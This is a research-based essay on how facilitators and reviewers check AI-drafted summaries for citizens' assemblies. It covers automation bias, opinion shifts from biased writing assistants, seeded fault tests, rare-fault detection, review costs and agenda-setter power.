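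Teachers had a checklist that gave them the answer, but on average their final grades were still roughly half as far from the deserved grade as the proposed grade had been, whoever had proposed it. The source of the proposal changed this distance by a few tenths of a point. No teachers graded these exercises without a proposal, so some of the remaining distance may come from teachers who don't simply award two points for each right answer. But the results suggest that any draft, including one by a human colleague, can keep a reviewer from reaching the right answer.

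The checklist resembles a completed coverage table for an AI draft. It listed every element and showed which were right, yet many teachers stopped short of the grade it implied. A reviewer might likewise see from a coverage table that a draft omits the night buses but add only "some residents mentioned transport", because the existing text still seems a reasonable starting point.

Goulas and colleagues' explanation for the harsh grades is less convincing than the finding. They suggest that teachers deferred to the AI because its strictness made it look competent. But teachers rated the AI as less able than the human colleague in both situations, and they were asked for these ratings only after they had graded. If strictness does make a machine seem rigorous, the closest equivalent in an assembly might be a dismissive summary, such as "residents offered little evidence about night workers".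 This is a guess, since an AI draft does not grade anyone.

Most of the teachers did not want to use AI for grading, but Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026) that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". This and the finding that sceptical online workers caught more errors can both be true, because the emissions experiment compared sceptics with enthusiasts, whereas Megalokonomou is describing teachers as a whole. A group can be sceptical on average and still defer to AI, while its most sceptical members defer less.

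The AI label had a clear effect on teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but little or none on their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the estimates overlap. Still, the results give organisers no reason to assume that the staff most comfortable with AI will be best at checking it.

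### When editing a text changes the editor

Editing a slanted draft may also change what the reviewer thinks. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for one side.

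People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness does not fully explain these effects, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and the assistant also influenced those who took four to six minutes over the task. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone.

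Few people noticed that the suggestions were one-sided. Only 10% said the assistant was not balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them, compared with 30% when it disagreed. The researchers had to estimate people's original views from a question asked at the end, but the pattern makes sense, because people have little reason to look for slant in a text that fits their opinion.

This is a reason to have reviewers from both sides. Suppose reviewers noticed slant at these rates and judged each draft independently. If six reviewers all shared the draft's leaning, the chance that at least one would notice the slant would be about 47%. With three from each side, it would be about 75%. The real benefit could be smaller, because the flight simulator experiment shows that people working together may not judge independently. But nobody had asked these writers to look for slant, and a reviewer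 who was looking for it might do better.

A later study by an overlapping team tested other subjects and tried to prevent the effect. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's two experiments, which Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The experiments had 2,582 participants in total.

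In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group wrote alone, and another wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests. A third read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without assistance. People who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the list had a weaker effect than writing with the assistant.

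The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had measured the 1,097 participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could see who changed their mind. Those who wrote with the biased assistant moved towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift.

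Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants with an AI assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most rejected the idea that it had influenced their thinking. The researchers measured only short-term effects, so the shifts in participants' views may have faded within days. But an assembly may vote only hours after a facilitator has edited the options, so even a brief shift could affect the vote.

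Warnings have worked in some other experiments. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, found that emphasising how often an AI system was wrong made people less likely to follow its incorrect suggestions in a medical task. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that telling people a chatbot favoured the opposing political party made it less persuasive. These warnings gave people a reason to discount advice or arguments they could see, but a writer absorbed in finishing a sentence may not notice that there is anything to discount.

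### What this means for a reviewer who edits

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the influence works. They interviewed 19 people while replaying each person's writing session on screen, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions. Suggestions often appeared before writers had worked out what they thought, and the writers then judged and built on the AI's idea instead of developing their own. Topics the assistant raised were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even apart from any words the writer had accepted directly. Yet writers felt fully in control, because they could always edit the text.

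Facilitators who edit an AI draft could easily have the same impression. Suppose one receives the draft that says most residents support a road charge, mentions cleaner air and quieter streets, and ends with "some residents had concerns". The facilitator changes "most residents" to "seven residents" and "some residents" to "others". The text is now more precise, and the facilitator has visibly worked on it. But it still gives only the reasons the AI chose to include, so the night buses and the exemption for disabled drivers are still missing.

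The edits also make the draft harder to question. The facilitator only improved the sentences already in the draft, but members who hear that a trained facilitator revised it may assume that the facilitator checked everything, and the facilitator may believe this too.

Unlike a reviewer, these writers were expressing their own opinions and had no discussion to represent faithfully. The researchers deliberately made the assistants one-sided, whereas an AI draft may be slanted only slightly or not at all. The suggestions also appeared while people were still writing. A facilitator receives a finished text, which is more like the list of arguments that had a weaker effect in the first Cornell experiment. Rewriting the draft with an AI assistant that suggests the next words would be much closer to what the participants did.

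The writing experiments are therefore good evidence that people can work on a slanted text without noticing the slant, and failing to notice it is enough to undermine a review. The experiments are weaker evidence that editing an AI draft will change a facilitator's own opinions.

### Reasons to expect more from facilitators

People can also trust machines too little. In the emissions experiment, 79% of workers rejected a correct reading because it looked wrong to them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. This is consistent with the mammogram experiment, because a doctor can give good advice too little weight in general and still follow a particular piece of bad advice.

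Reviewers in settings closer to an assembly have also caught faults. Scottish officials corrected many of the themes Consult assigned. Members of the Irish assembly on abortion noticed that a ballot drafted without AI left out the woman's rights.

Both groups could check the draft against something independent of it. The officials had each response in front of them, and the Irish members knew what they cared about.

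Facilitators often have such a standard too, because they were in the room. By the end of an assembly, they also know more about the subject than most people do when they first read about it. In the experiment on ranked-choice voting, people who had already come across the subject were less swayed by slanted search results.

Training may help as well. Unlike online workers and radiologists, facilitators learn to listen for people who have not spoken and to keep their own opinions out of a summary. But the Greek teachers were trained too, and grading was part of their daily work. Facilitators' skills are also mostly for running a conversation, and they may have had no practice in comparing a paragraph with 50 pages of transcript.

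How much a facilitator's advantages help depends on the draft. Facilitators are probably much better than the people in these experiments at reviewing a summary of their own table's discussion, written minutes after it ended. But when the draft summarizes forty tables, they may rely on the text almost as much as a stranger would.

Even when a facilitator reviews a draft about their own table, its agreement with their memory is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, and so gave too much weight to agreement between them. A facilitator could make the same mistake. If one resident spoke about parking for twenty minutes, parking may dominate both the transcript that the AI summarised and the facilitator's memory. The draft will then seem right to the facilitator, even if it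 omits the resident who spoke once about night buses.

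## Measuring and improving a reviewer's detection

Approval rate is the easiest thing to record about reviewers, but a reviewer who checks every draft can have the same rate as one who reads none.

### What an approval rate hides

Three quantities determine the rate:

- *s* is the share of drafts that are slanted.
- *h* is the share of slanted drafts that the reviewer rejects.
- *f* is the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects.

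approval rate = (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) + *s*(1 − *h*)

The first term covers the sound drafts that the reviewer approves, and the second covers the slanted ones that get through. Suppose 10% of drafts are slanted. A careful reviewer rejects 80% of the slanted drafts and 2% of the sound ones. Another reviewer reads nothing and rejects 9.8% of drafts at random. This is what happens to 1,000 drafts:

| Reviewer | Slanted, rejected | Slanted, approved | Sound, rejected | Sound, approved | Total approved |
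|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80 | 20 | 18 | 882 | 902 |
| Random | 10 | 90 | 88 | 812 | 902 |

The careful reviewer and the random reviewer both approve 90.2% of drafts. About 2% of the drafts the careful reviewer approves are slanted, compared with 10% for the random reviewer, and 10% is no better than having no review.

A rejection target would not help, because the second reviewer already meets it. Counting edits has the same weakness, since a reviewer who moves a comma in every draft has an edit rate of 100%. For reviewers who edit, *h* should be the share of slanted drafts from which their edits remove the slant.

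Organisers therefore need to know *h* and *f* separately. They can't calculate either from ordinary reviews, because nobody knows for certain which real drafts were slanted.

### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, organisers plant a known fault in a draft and see whether the reviewer catches it. Many airports test baggage screeners this way, using software that adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports record how many planted threats each officer detects. At many of them, an officer who falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

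Officers at the airport in their study caught 88% of the planted threats, but when 51 officers rated 600 of the planted images, they found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene. If officers can recognise a planted image because it looks odd, the test measures the wrong skill. Reviewers could also recognise a planted draft this way, for example if an organiser's sentence stands out from the AI system's prose.

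Organisers could make planted drafts like this:

1. Take a real AI draft that people on both sides of the issue have checked and accept as sound.
2. Introduce one fault, such as deleting "because people who work night shifts have no buses", and match the style of the surrounding text.
3. Ask one person from each side whether the new version is slanted, and discard it if they disagree.
4. Give the slanted version to some reviewers and the sound version to others.

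The sound versions are needed to estimate *f*. Without them, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The third step limits the test to fairly clear slant, so reviewers will probably do worse on subtler cases.

The planted faults should vary in kind and severity. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors at different levels of severity in scientific papers, and most AI reviewers caught more of the blatant ones than the subtle ones. An organiser could therefore get a high detection rate just by planting obvious faults.

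Omissions should be scored separately from other errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. Omissions are hard for people to spot too.

Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, ran a test of this kind on people. Students on a data science course wrote a short proposal and received eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. One flaw was an invented theory with fictitious references. Some students only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while others also had to write down their reasons. The main comparison covered 129 students:

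| Students' task | Flawed suggestions rejected (*h*) | Sound suggestions rejected (*f*) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 35% | 19% |
| Accept or reject, with a written reason | 59% | 14% |

Giving written reasons led students to reject more flawed suggestions without rejecting more sound ones. If the researchers had counted only accepted suggestions, they could not have told whether students were judging better or were just more suspicious of every suggestion. Many of the reasons were superficial, and students who gave them still accepted 41% of the flawed suggestions.

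### How many drafts to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of the planted faults. The true detection rate could still be quite different, depending on the size of the test:

| Faults planted | Faults caught | 95% confidence interval for *h* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% |
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74% to 85% |

Even a perfect score on a short test leaves a reviewer's true detection rate quite uncertain. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor caught all 12 planted software defects, but the confidence interval for its detection rate ran from 75.8% to 100%.

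Ten planted drafts are enough to expose rubber-stamping, though. A reviewer with a true detection rate of 80% will catch at least five of the ten 99% of the time. The reviewer who rejects 9.8% of drafts at random will catch that many less than 0.2% of the time. So a short test can identify someone who isn't checking, but it can't rank two reasonably careful reviewers.

Organisers can pool results to learn about the team. Ten reviewers who each check ten planted drafts provide 100 observations, as long as they don't all see the same ten. If they do, one unusually hard draft can distort everyone's score.

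Estimating *f* takes more drafts when *f* is small. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 2% of sound drafts will, on average, make only one such mistake in 50 sound drafts.

Showing that a drafting system no longer needs review is harder still. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses a standard rule: to be 95% confident that an error rate is below a given level, you need a number of error-free checks equal to about three divided by that level. To show that fewer than 2% of drafts are slanted, an assembly would have to audit about 150 drafts and find no slanted ones. An assembly that produces only 60 drafts can't show a rate below about 5%, even if every draft is sound.

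### Keeping planted drafts away from the group

A planted draft deliberately misrepresents what people said, so the group must never vote on one. One safe design gives reviewers planted copies only of drafts that somebody else is responsible for. Suppose one reviewer handles the road charge and another handles parking. The parking reviewer may receive a slanted copy of the road charge draft, but only the road charge reviewer's version can go to the group. If the parking reviewer approves the slanted copy, the only effect is that the organisers record a miss.

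Someone who is not a reviewer should keep the list of planted copies and check the final documents against it before the plenary. That person should also tell reviewers about each planted fault as soon as they decide, so that they don't go on believing it.

This design doesn't work for facilitators who review their own table's draft, because nobody else can review the real version from memory. Organisers can instead test these facilitators in training, using a practice discussion they all attended. They can test a panel of participants the same way, because participants who see a planted claim in a real review might repeat it at their tables.

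Reviewers and members should know in advance that the organisers use planted drafts. A member who found out later that someone had deliberately distorted their words would have good reason to distrust the other drafts.

### Rare faults are easier to miss

People searching for a target are more likely to miss it when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport officers show the same effect.

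*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other items about equally well whether targets were rare or common, but they wanted more evidence before reporting a target when targets were rare. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the published average may be too high.

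If reading drafts works the same way, a better drafting system will make reviewers less likely to catch the slant that remains. The better system could still be worth having. For example, if the share of slanted drafts falls from 10% to 2% and the reviewer's detection rate falls from 80% to 60%, undetected slanted drafts fall from 2% to 0.8% of all drafts.

But slant is much harder to define than a gun, and with vaguer categories the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items that varied along a continuous scale, without being told whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include more borderline items in it. A reviewer who rarely sees clear slant might start objecting to harmless wording in the same way, which is another reason to keep measuring *f* as well as *h*.

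Planted faults can themselves reduce misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers added displays with known targets and showed the answer after each added display, and false alarms stayed rare.

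However, when students had to look for either a T or an O and all the planted targets were the same letter, they got no better at finding the other. Planting only loaded phrases might therefore not help reviewers notice omissions.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment with real annotation work, found a less favourable trade-off. Its 290 participants looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. One image in three had a known answer, and participants received feedback on those images. When the researchers made half of these images cancerous, instead of 20%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people read each scan.

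These results also affect how organisers should interpret a seeded test. If half the drafts in a training session are slanted, reviewers will expect slant and will probably score better than they would in everyday work. Mixing a few slanted drafts in with real ones gives a more realistic estimate.

Several other remedies for missed rare targets have failed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and those raised false alarms. Becker and colleagues add that neither splitting each display in two nor showing people which areas they had not yet looked at reduced the effect. Organisers shouldn't expect much from an "approve" button that stays grey for two minutes, which is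 the nearest equivalent to a forced delay in a drafting tool.

### Writing a summary before seeing the draft

A coverage table works best if the reviewer lists what people said and only then reads the draft. The closest experiments show that doing so does not give complete protection.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI made them more accurate overall, but the study also found an automation bias rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert who had been right alone then followed wrong advice. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate.

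Tao and colleagues' students also did their own writing first, and when they weren't required to give reasons, they accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions. Neither experiment had a group that saw the AI's work first, so neither shows how much worse people would have done without their own version.

A facilitator would probably benefit more than the pathologists, because the facilitator can keep the list next to the draft, while the pathologists had two weeks to forget their first answers. The facilitator should use the list only to find missing points, since its emphasis reflects one person's view of the discussion.

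### Comparing the draft with a sample of contributions

Reviewers who did not attend the deliberation need to read some of what participants said. The officials who tested Consult, for example, noticed missing themes only when they read individual responses.

A random sample will reveal the omission of a common concern, but it can easily miss a rare one. Suppose each of 100 members makes one contribution and the reviewer reads 20 of them:

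| Members who raised the concern | Chance that it appears in the sample |
|---|---|
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 10 | 90% |

Someone other than the reviewer should draw the sample, so that it doesn't favour contributions that are easy to find or pleasant to read.

How the contributions are arranged also matters. In an experiment by Xu, Liu and colleagues (*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, 2026), 18 people answered ten questions about an AI summary of 60 articles. They averaged 6.33 correct answers with the articles in a plain list and 8.61 with similar articles placed near each other. They did equally well when the articles followed the order of the summary's sentences, and finished in about 8 minutes instead of 12. The largest gains came on questions about which topics the articles covered and how many articles discussed each one.

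The faster arrangement may not be the best for finding slant. If a reviewer starts from the draft's sentences, a concern the draft leaves out has no obvious place. Grouping contributions by topic makes such an omission easier to see. In Xu and colleagues' demonstration, 26 of the 60 articles formed a group about science that the summary had largely ignored.

Software can help check whether a summary covers a point that someone has already named. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability that a language model assigns to the original summary. If changing "no night buses" to "no school buses" makes almost no difference, the summary probably didn't mention the night buses. But somebody has to choose the fact first, so this can't replace reading.

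### More time and fewer drafts

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested how time affects people's ability to catch an AI's errors. They asked 47 people to predict whether students would pass a course, with the help of an AI prediction. In some cases, the researchers had secretly reversed a correct prediction. People disagreed with 48% of these false predictions when they had 10 seconds, and 67% when they had 25.

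A second experiment with 479 people was less encouraging. Some participants got extra time whenever the AI had low confidence in its prediction. When such a prediction was wrong, they gave the right answer 37.5% of the time, hardly more often than participants who always had the same, shorter time (36.4%). The figure rose to 43.8% when a notice also told participants that the AI's confidence was low. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

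In later work, Rosbach and colleagues found that experts under time pressure did not switch from correct answers to wrong ones more often, but when they did switch, their errors were larger. They also relied more on the AI.

These tasks took seconds, whereas reading a draft takes minutes. Lijo offers a simple model for longer checks. If it takes *k* minutes on average to find a fault, the chance of finding it within *t* minutes is

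1 − e^(−*t*/*k*)

Suppose the average is five minutes and a reviewer has two hours. With 40 drafts, the reviewer can spend three minutes on each and has a 45% chance of finding a given fault. With ten drafts, the time rises to 12 minutes each and the chance to 91%. The model applies only if the reviewer is looking in the right place, so extra time with the draft alone won't reveal an omission.

I know of no direct test of limiting the number of drafts, and doing it by merging them is risky. If an organiser merges 40 drafts into ten, each new draft covers four times as much discussion and leaves out more of it. It is safer to add reviewers, or to review closely only the drafts that the group will vote on.

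Lijo's model also shows how long a reviewer should spend checking a draft. Suppose a slanted draft that gets through wastes six minutes of a 100-person plenary, or 600 minutes of members' time, while repairing it beforehand takes ten minutes. If 10% of drafts are slanted, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft. A reviewer who believes that only 1% are slanted will stop after about 50 seconds and find just 15% of the faults. The six- and ten-minute figures are invented, and a slanted draft that changes a vote would do far more harm, but the effect of overconfidence doesn't depend on the exact figures.

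Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when they gave the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Organisers should therefore be careful about telling reviewers that a drafting system is nearly always right.

### Labels and questions

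AI drafts usually read well, which may make them look more finished than they are. Atlassian, a workplace software company, tested this by having 903 office workers review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It did not explain how employees would learn about the new service, and it measured success by website visits instead of the number of requests.

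Workers who saw an AI-polished version were 22% less likely to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second than those who saw rough notes. They also spent 62% longer on it. Atlassian says labelling the polished version "Early Draft" almost entirely removed the effect.

This is Atlassian's own study, and the label came with an explicit request for feedback, which alone might explain the result. The company's summary also gives no detection rates for the labelled version. Still, a label is easy to add, and "AI draft, not yet checked" is accurate.

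Better evidence supports asking reviewers specific questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, and a third did both.

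The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Answering both sets may be no better, or even worse. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so reviewers' opinions are a poor guide to which questions work.

Before approving the road charge draft, a reviewer could answer in writing, "What does this draft assume the opponents object to?" A reviewer who can't answer has found that the draft leaves out the night buses. General warnings seem weaker, since telling people that a writing assistant was biased did not stop it from shifting their opinions. A small bonus for accuracy also made no clear difference in the emissions experiment.

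### Reviewers who disagree

A second reviewer helps only by noticing things the first one misses. In the flight simulator, pairs did no better than people working alone, and the studies of rare targets gave conflicting results on whether a second searcher helps. Litvak's AI systems missed partly different errors, so the best one found 71 of the 100 errors while all of them together found 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms.

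The experiment with opinionated writing assistants is a reason to include reviewers from both sides of an issue, but the evidence is indirect because none of these experiments paired reviewers who disagreed about the subject.

The rule for combining their judgements can matter more than the number of reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each catch 60% of slanted drafts, reject 5% of sound ones, and make their mistakes independently:

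| Rule | Slanted drafts stopped | Sound drafts stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either reviewer can stop a draft | 84% | 10% |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36% | 0.25% |

Majority votes can be as bad as the second rule. In an earlier experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of images contained one. Majority votes of seven people missed even more, because when most people miss a fault, the majority will usually miss it too. A review panel should therefore let any one member send a draft back, and accept that some sound drafts will be sent back too. The reviewers should decide separately before they talk, so that one confident reviewer can't decide the outcome.

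### What it costs for 100 members

Suppose 100 members sit at 14 tables. An AI system summarises each table's discussion and then combines the summaries into six options. Each facilitator checks their own table's summary. Four other reviewers form two pairs, each with one supporter and one opponent of the main proposal, and each pair reviews three options.

A reviewer spends 30 minutes on an option. Reading 20 contributions of about 150 words takes 12 minutes, which leaves 18 minutes for comparing them with the draft.

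| Task | People | Minutes each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the table's main points before seeing the draft | 14 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Check the table's draft against the list | 14 | 12 | 2.8 |
| Check three options, working separately | 4 | 90 | 6.0 |
| Check a planted copy of one of the other pair's options | 4 | 30 | 2.0 |
| Compare notes within each pair | 4 | 30 | 2.0 |
| One round of drafting | | | 15.1 |

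Before the assembly, the four reviewers also take a test with ten slanted and ten sound drafts. At 12 minutes per draft, the test takes them 16 hours in total, and preparing the drafts takes another 10 hours at half an hour each. With four rounds of drafting, the total for the review is about 87 hours. If members meet for four days of seven hours, they spend 2,800 hours in total, so the review adds about 3% to that time.

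The waiting time may be a bigger problem than the hours of work. The facilitators need 22 minutes and the pairs another two and a half hours, so a round fits overnight but not into a lunch break. With six pairs instead of two, each reviewing one option, the reviewers would finish in 70 minutes. That would add four hours of work per round, all spent on planted copies, and the organisers would have to find and test eight more people.

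## The power that comes with rejecting, choosing and editing drafts

Even a reviewer who catches every fault in the AI drafts influences what the group votes on. Economists and political scientists have modelled this kind of power since the 1970s, mostly for school budgets and legislative committees. Their models also apply to a reviewer of AI drafts, who can withhold or change a proposal before anyone votes.

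### A single offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) describes an official who puts one spending proposal to the voters. If at least half of them accept it, it takes effect. Otherwise the status quo, which might be last year's budget or no money at all, stays in force. Most voters may want something in between, but they can't vote for it because it isn't on the ballot. The official can therefore propose more spending than most of them want, as long as enough of them like the status quo even less.

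Suppose five residents want road charges of £2, £4, £5, £7 and £9 respectively. Each prefers whichever amount is nearer to their own, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. There is currently no charge. The middle choice, £5, would beat any other amount in a head-to-head vote.

But this resident would also vote for £9 rather than nothing, because £9 is £4 too high and £0 is £5 too low. Each resident will accept up to twice the amount they want, so their limits are £4, £8, £10, £14 and £18. If indifferent residents vote yes, as Romer and Rosenthal assume, at least three of the five will vote for any charge up to £10.

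The limit falls if the city already has a charge:

| Charge already in force | Highest charge that can pass |
|---|---|
| £0 | £10 |
| £2 | £8 |
| £4 | £6 |
| £5 | No increase can pass |

The worse the status quo is for voters, the more the official can get. Romer and Rosenthal reach a conclusion they admit seems perverse, that voters may be better off if officials can impose part of a tax without asking them. If the city could charge £4 without a vote, the most it could get in a vote would be £6, which four of the five residents prefer to £10.

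They also give the example of a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters will approve a new one so expensive that all of them would have preferred a cheaper one. Similarly, if an assembly's organisers warn members on the last afternoon that they must agree on this draft or send the city nothing, the warning could give more power to whoever prepared the draft.

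Requiring a larger majority limits how far the setter can go. If four of the five residents have to agree, the highest charge that can pass falls from £10 to £8. However, the requirement also makes it easier for a minority to keep the status quo.

### What each kind of review is worth

Now suppose an AI system writes the drafts and a reviewer decides what reaches the five residents. The result depends on what the reviewer wants and may do:

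| The reviewer may | The reviewer wants | AI drafts | The group receives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only reject | £1 | £5 | Nothing | £0 |
| Choose one | £9 | £4, £5 and £8 | £8 | £8 |
| Edit freely | £9 | Any | £9 | £9 |
| Choose or edit, but the group may amend | £9 | Any | £8 or £9 | £5 |

In the first row, the draft charge of £5 would have won the residents' vote by four to one. The reviewer blocks it because they want a charge of £1, which is closer to £0 than to £5.

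The right to reject gives much less power to a reviewer who wants a high charge. Someone who wants £9 prefers the draft's £5 to no charge, so they will let it through. Only a reviewer who wants less than £2.50 gains by blocking it. A rule that reviewers may reject but not edit therefore favours people who are content with things as they are, even though it may sound neutral.

Choosing and editing also help reviewers who want change. In the second row, the reviewer sends £8, which passes even though £5 would have beaten it. In the third row, the reviewer writes in £9, which passes by three votes to two. Here, editing moves the result only £1 further than choosing does, because one draft was already close to what the reviewer wanted.

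### More drafts give the reviewer more power

Organisers might ask an AI system for several drafts so that no single one dominates. This gives more power to whoever chooses among them, which may be a reviewer rather than the group.

Suppose the system writes *n* drafts, each with a random amount between £0 and £10, and the reviewer must send one. Any of them would pass. On average, *n* random amounts divide the range into *n* + 1 equal gaps, and the highest amount is one gap below £10. A reviewer who wants the highest possible charge can therefore expect to send

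£10 × *n*/(*n* + 1)

A reviewer who wants the lowest charge will, on average, send a draft with a charge of £10/(*n* + 1). If the five residents chose for themselves by majority vote, they would pick the draft nearest to £5.

| Drafts | Highest, on average | Lowest, on average | Average distance from £5 of the nearest draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £5.00 | £5.00 | £2.50 |
| 3 | £7.50 | £2.50 | £1.25 |
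| 9 | £9.00 | £1.00 | £0.50 |
| 32 | £9.70 | £0.30 | £0.15 |

The choice between the two reviewers makes no difference when there is one draft, but with nine drafts the charge is £8 higher under one reviewer than under the other. The last row matches the Habermas Machine's example of 32 candidate statements. A facilitator who picked one of those statements by hand would have almost as much power as a facilitator who could write anything.

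A shortlist only partly solves this. If the reviewer sends the three highest of nine drafts, at about £7, £8 and £9, the residents will choose £7, which is better for most of them than £9 but still well above £5.

If the AI system writes a new draft after each rejection, a reviewer can use the right to reject as a way to choose, by rejecting drafts until a suitable one arrives. Suppose the system will write at most three drafts, the reviewer can't go back to an earlier one, and the last must go to the group. A reviewer who wants a high charge should send the first draft only if it is above £6.25, and the second only if it is above £5. The resulting charge averages £6.95, compared with £7.50 for a reviewer who sees all three drafts together. With up to nine drafts, seen one at a time, the average rises to £8.50. Organisers who want reviewers only to block bad drafts should therefore limit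 how many new drafts they can request.

Real drafts are unlikely to be spread so evenly, as ChatGPT's near-identical questions in the Finnish assembly suggest. If all the drafts lie between £4 and £6, a reviewer with nine of them can expect to send only £5.80. The reviewer then has little power, but the AI system has more, because it has ruled out every amount below £4 and above £6.

### Why the group's right to amend matters

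Suppose the reviewer sends £9 and members may amend it. One of them proposes £5. The residents who want £2, £4 and £5 vote for the change, the one who wants £9 votes against it, and the one who wants £7 is indifferent. The amended draft then beats £0 by four votes to one. A draft of £8 would also be amended to £5 and then pass.

The rules have to allow large enough amendments. If they allowed only "minor changes" of up to £1, members could lower the £9 draft to £8 but no further. Someone also has to think of the change. This is easy when the draft contains a number, but members can't restore an exemption for disabled drivers if nobody remembers it.

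The person who rules on amendments also sets the agenda. The chair of the Irish assembly on abortion, for example, kept a proposed deletion from a vote.

A group's right to amend drafts is useless if the reviewer sends none, and it can give the reviewer a reason to send none. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, examine this problem in the US Congress, where committees act as gatekeepers for bills on their subject. If a committee releases a bill, it risks being "rolled", meaning that the other members may amend the bill until the committee would have preferred no bill at all. Shepsle and Weingast attribute this point to a 1983 article by Denzau and Mackay.

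The reviewer who wants £1 faces the same danger. Suppose the AI draft also sets the charge at £1. If the group can't amend it, the reviewer sends it, and all five residents vote for it because each prefers £1 to £0. If the group can amend it, the reviewer expects them to raise the charge to £5, and so rejects the draft. The charge stays at £0, so the right to amend has made all five residents worse off. To benefit from the right, the residents also need to be able to bring back a rejected draft or propose one of their own.

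Even that may not be enough if the reviewer checks the text again at the end. Members of the US House of Representatives can force a bill out of a committee with a petition, but they seldom do, and the bills they force out rarely become law. Shepsle and Weingast argue that this is because the committee gets a second chance to block the bill. When the two chambers pass different versions of a bill, delegates from each negotiate a joint version, and either delegation can refuse to agree. In the negotiations of 1981 to 1983, nearly all the delegates came from the committees that had handled the bills.

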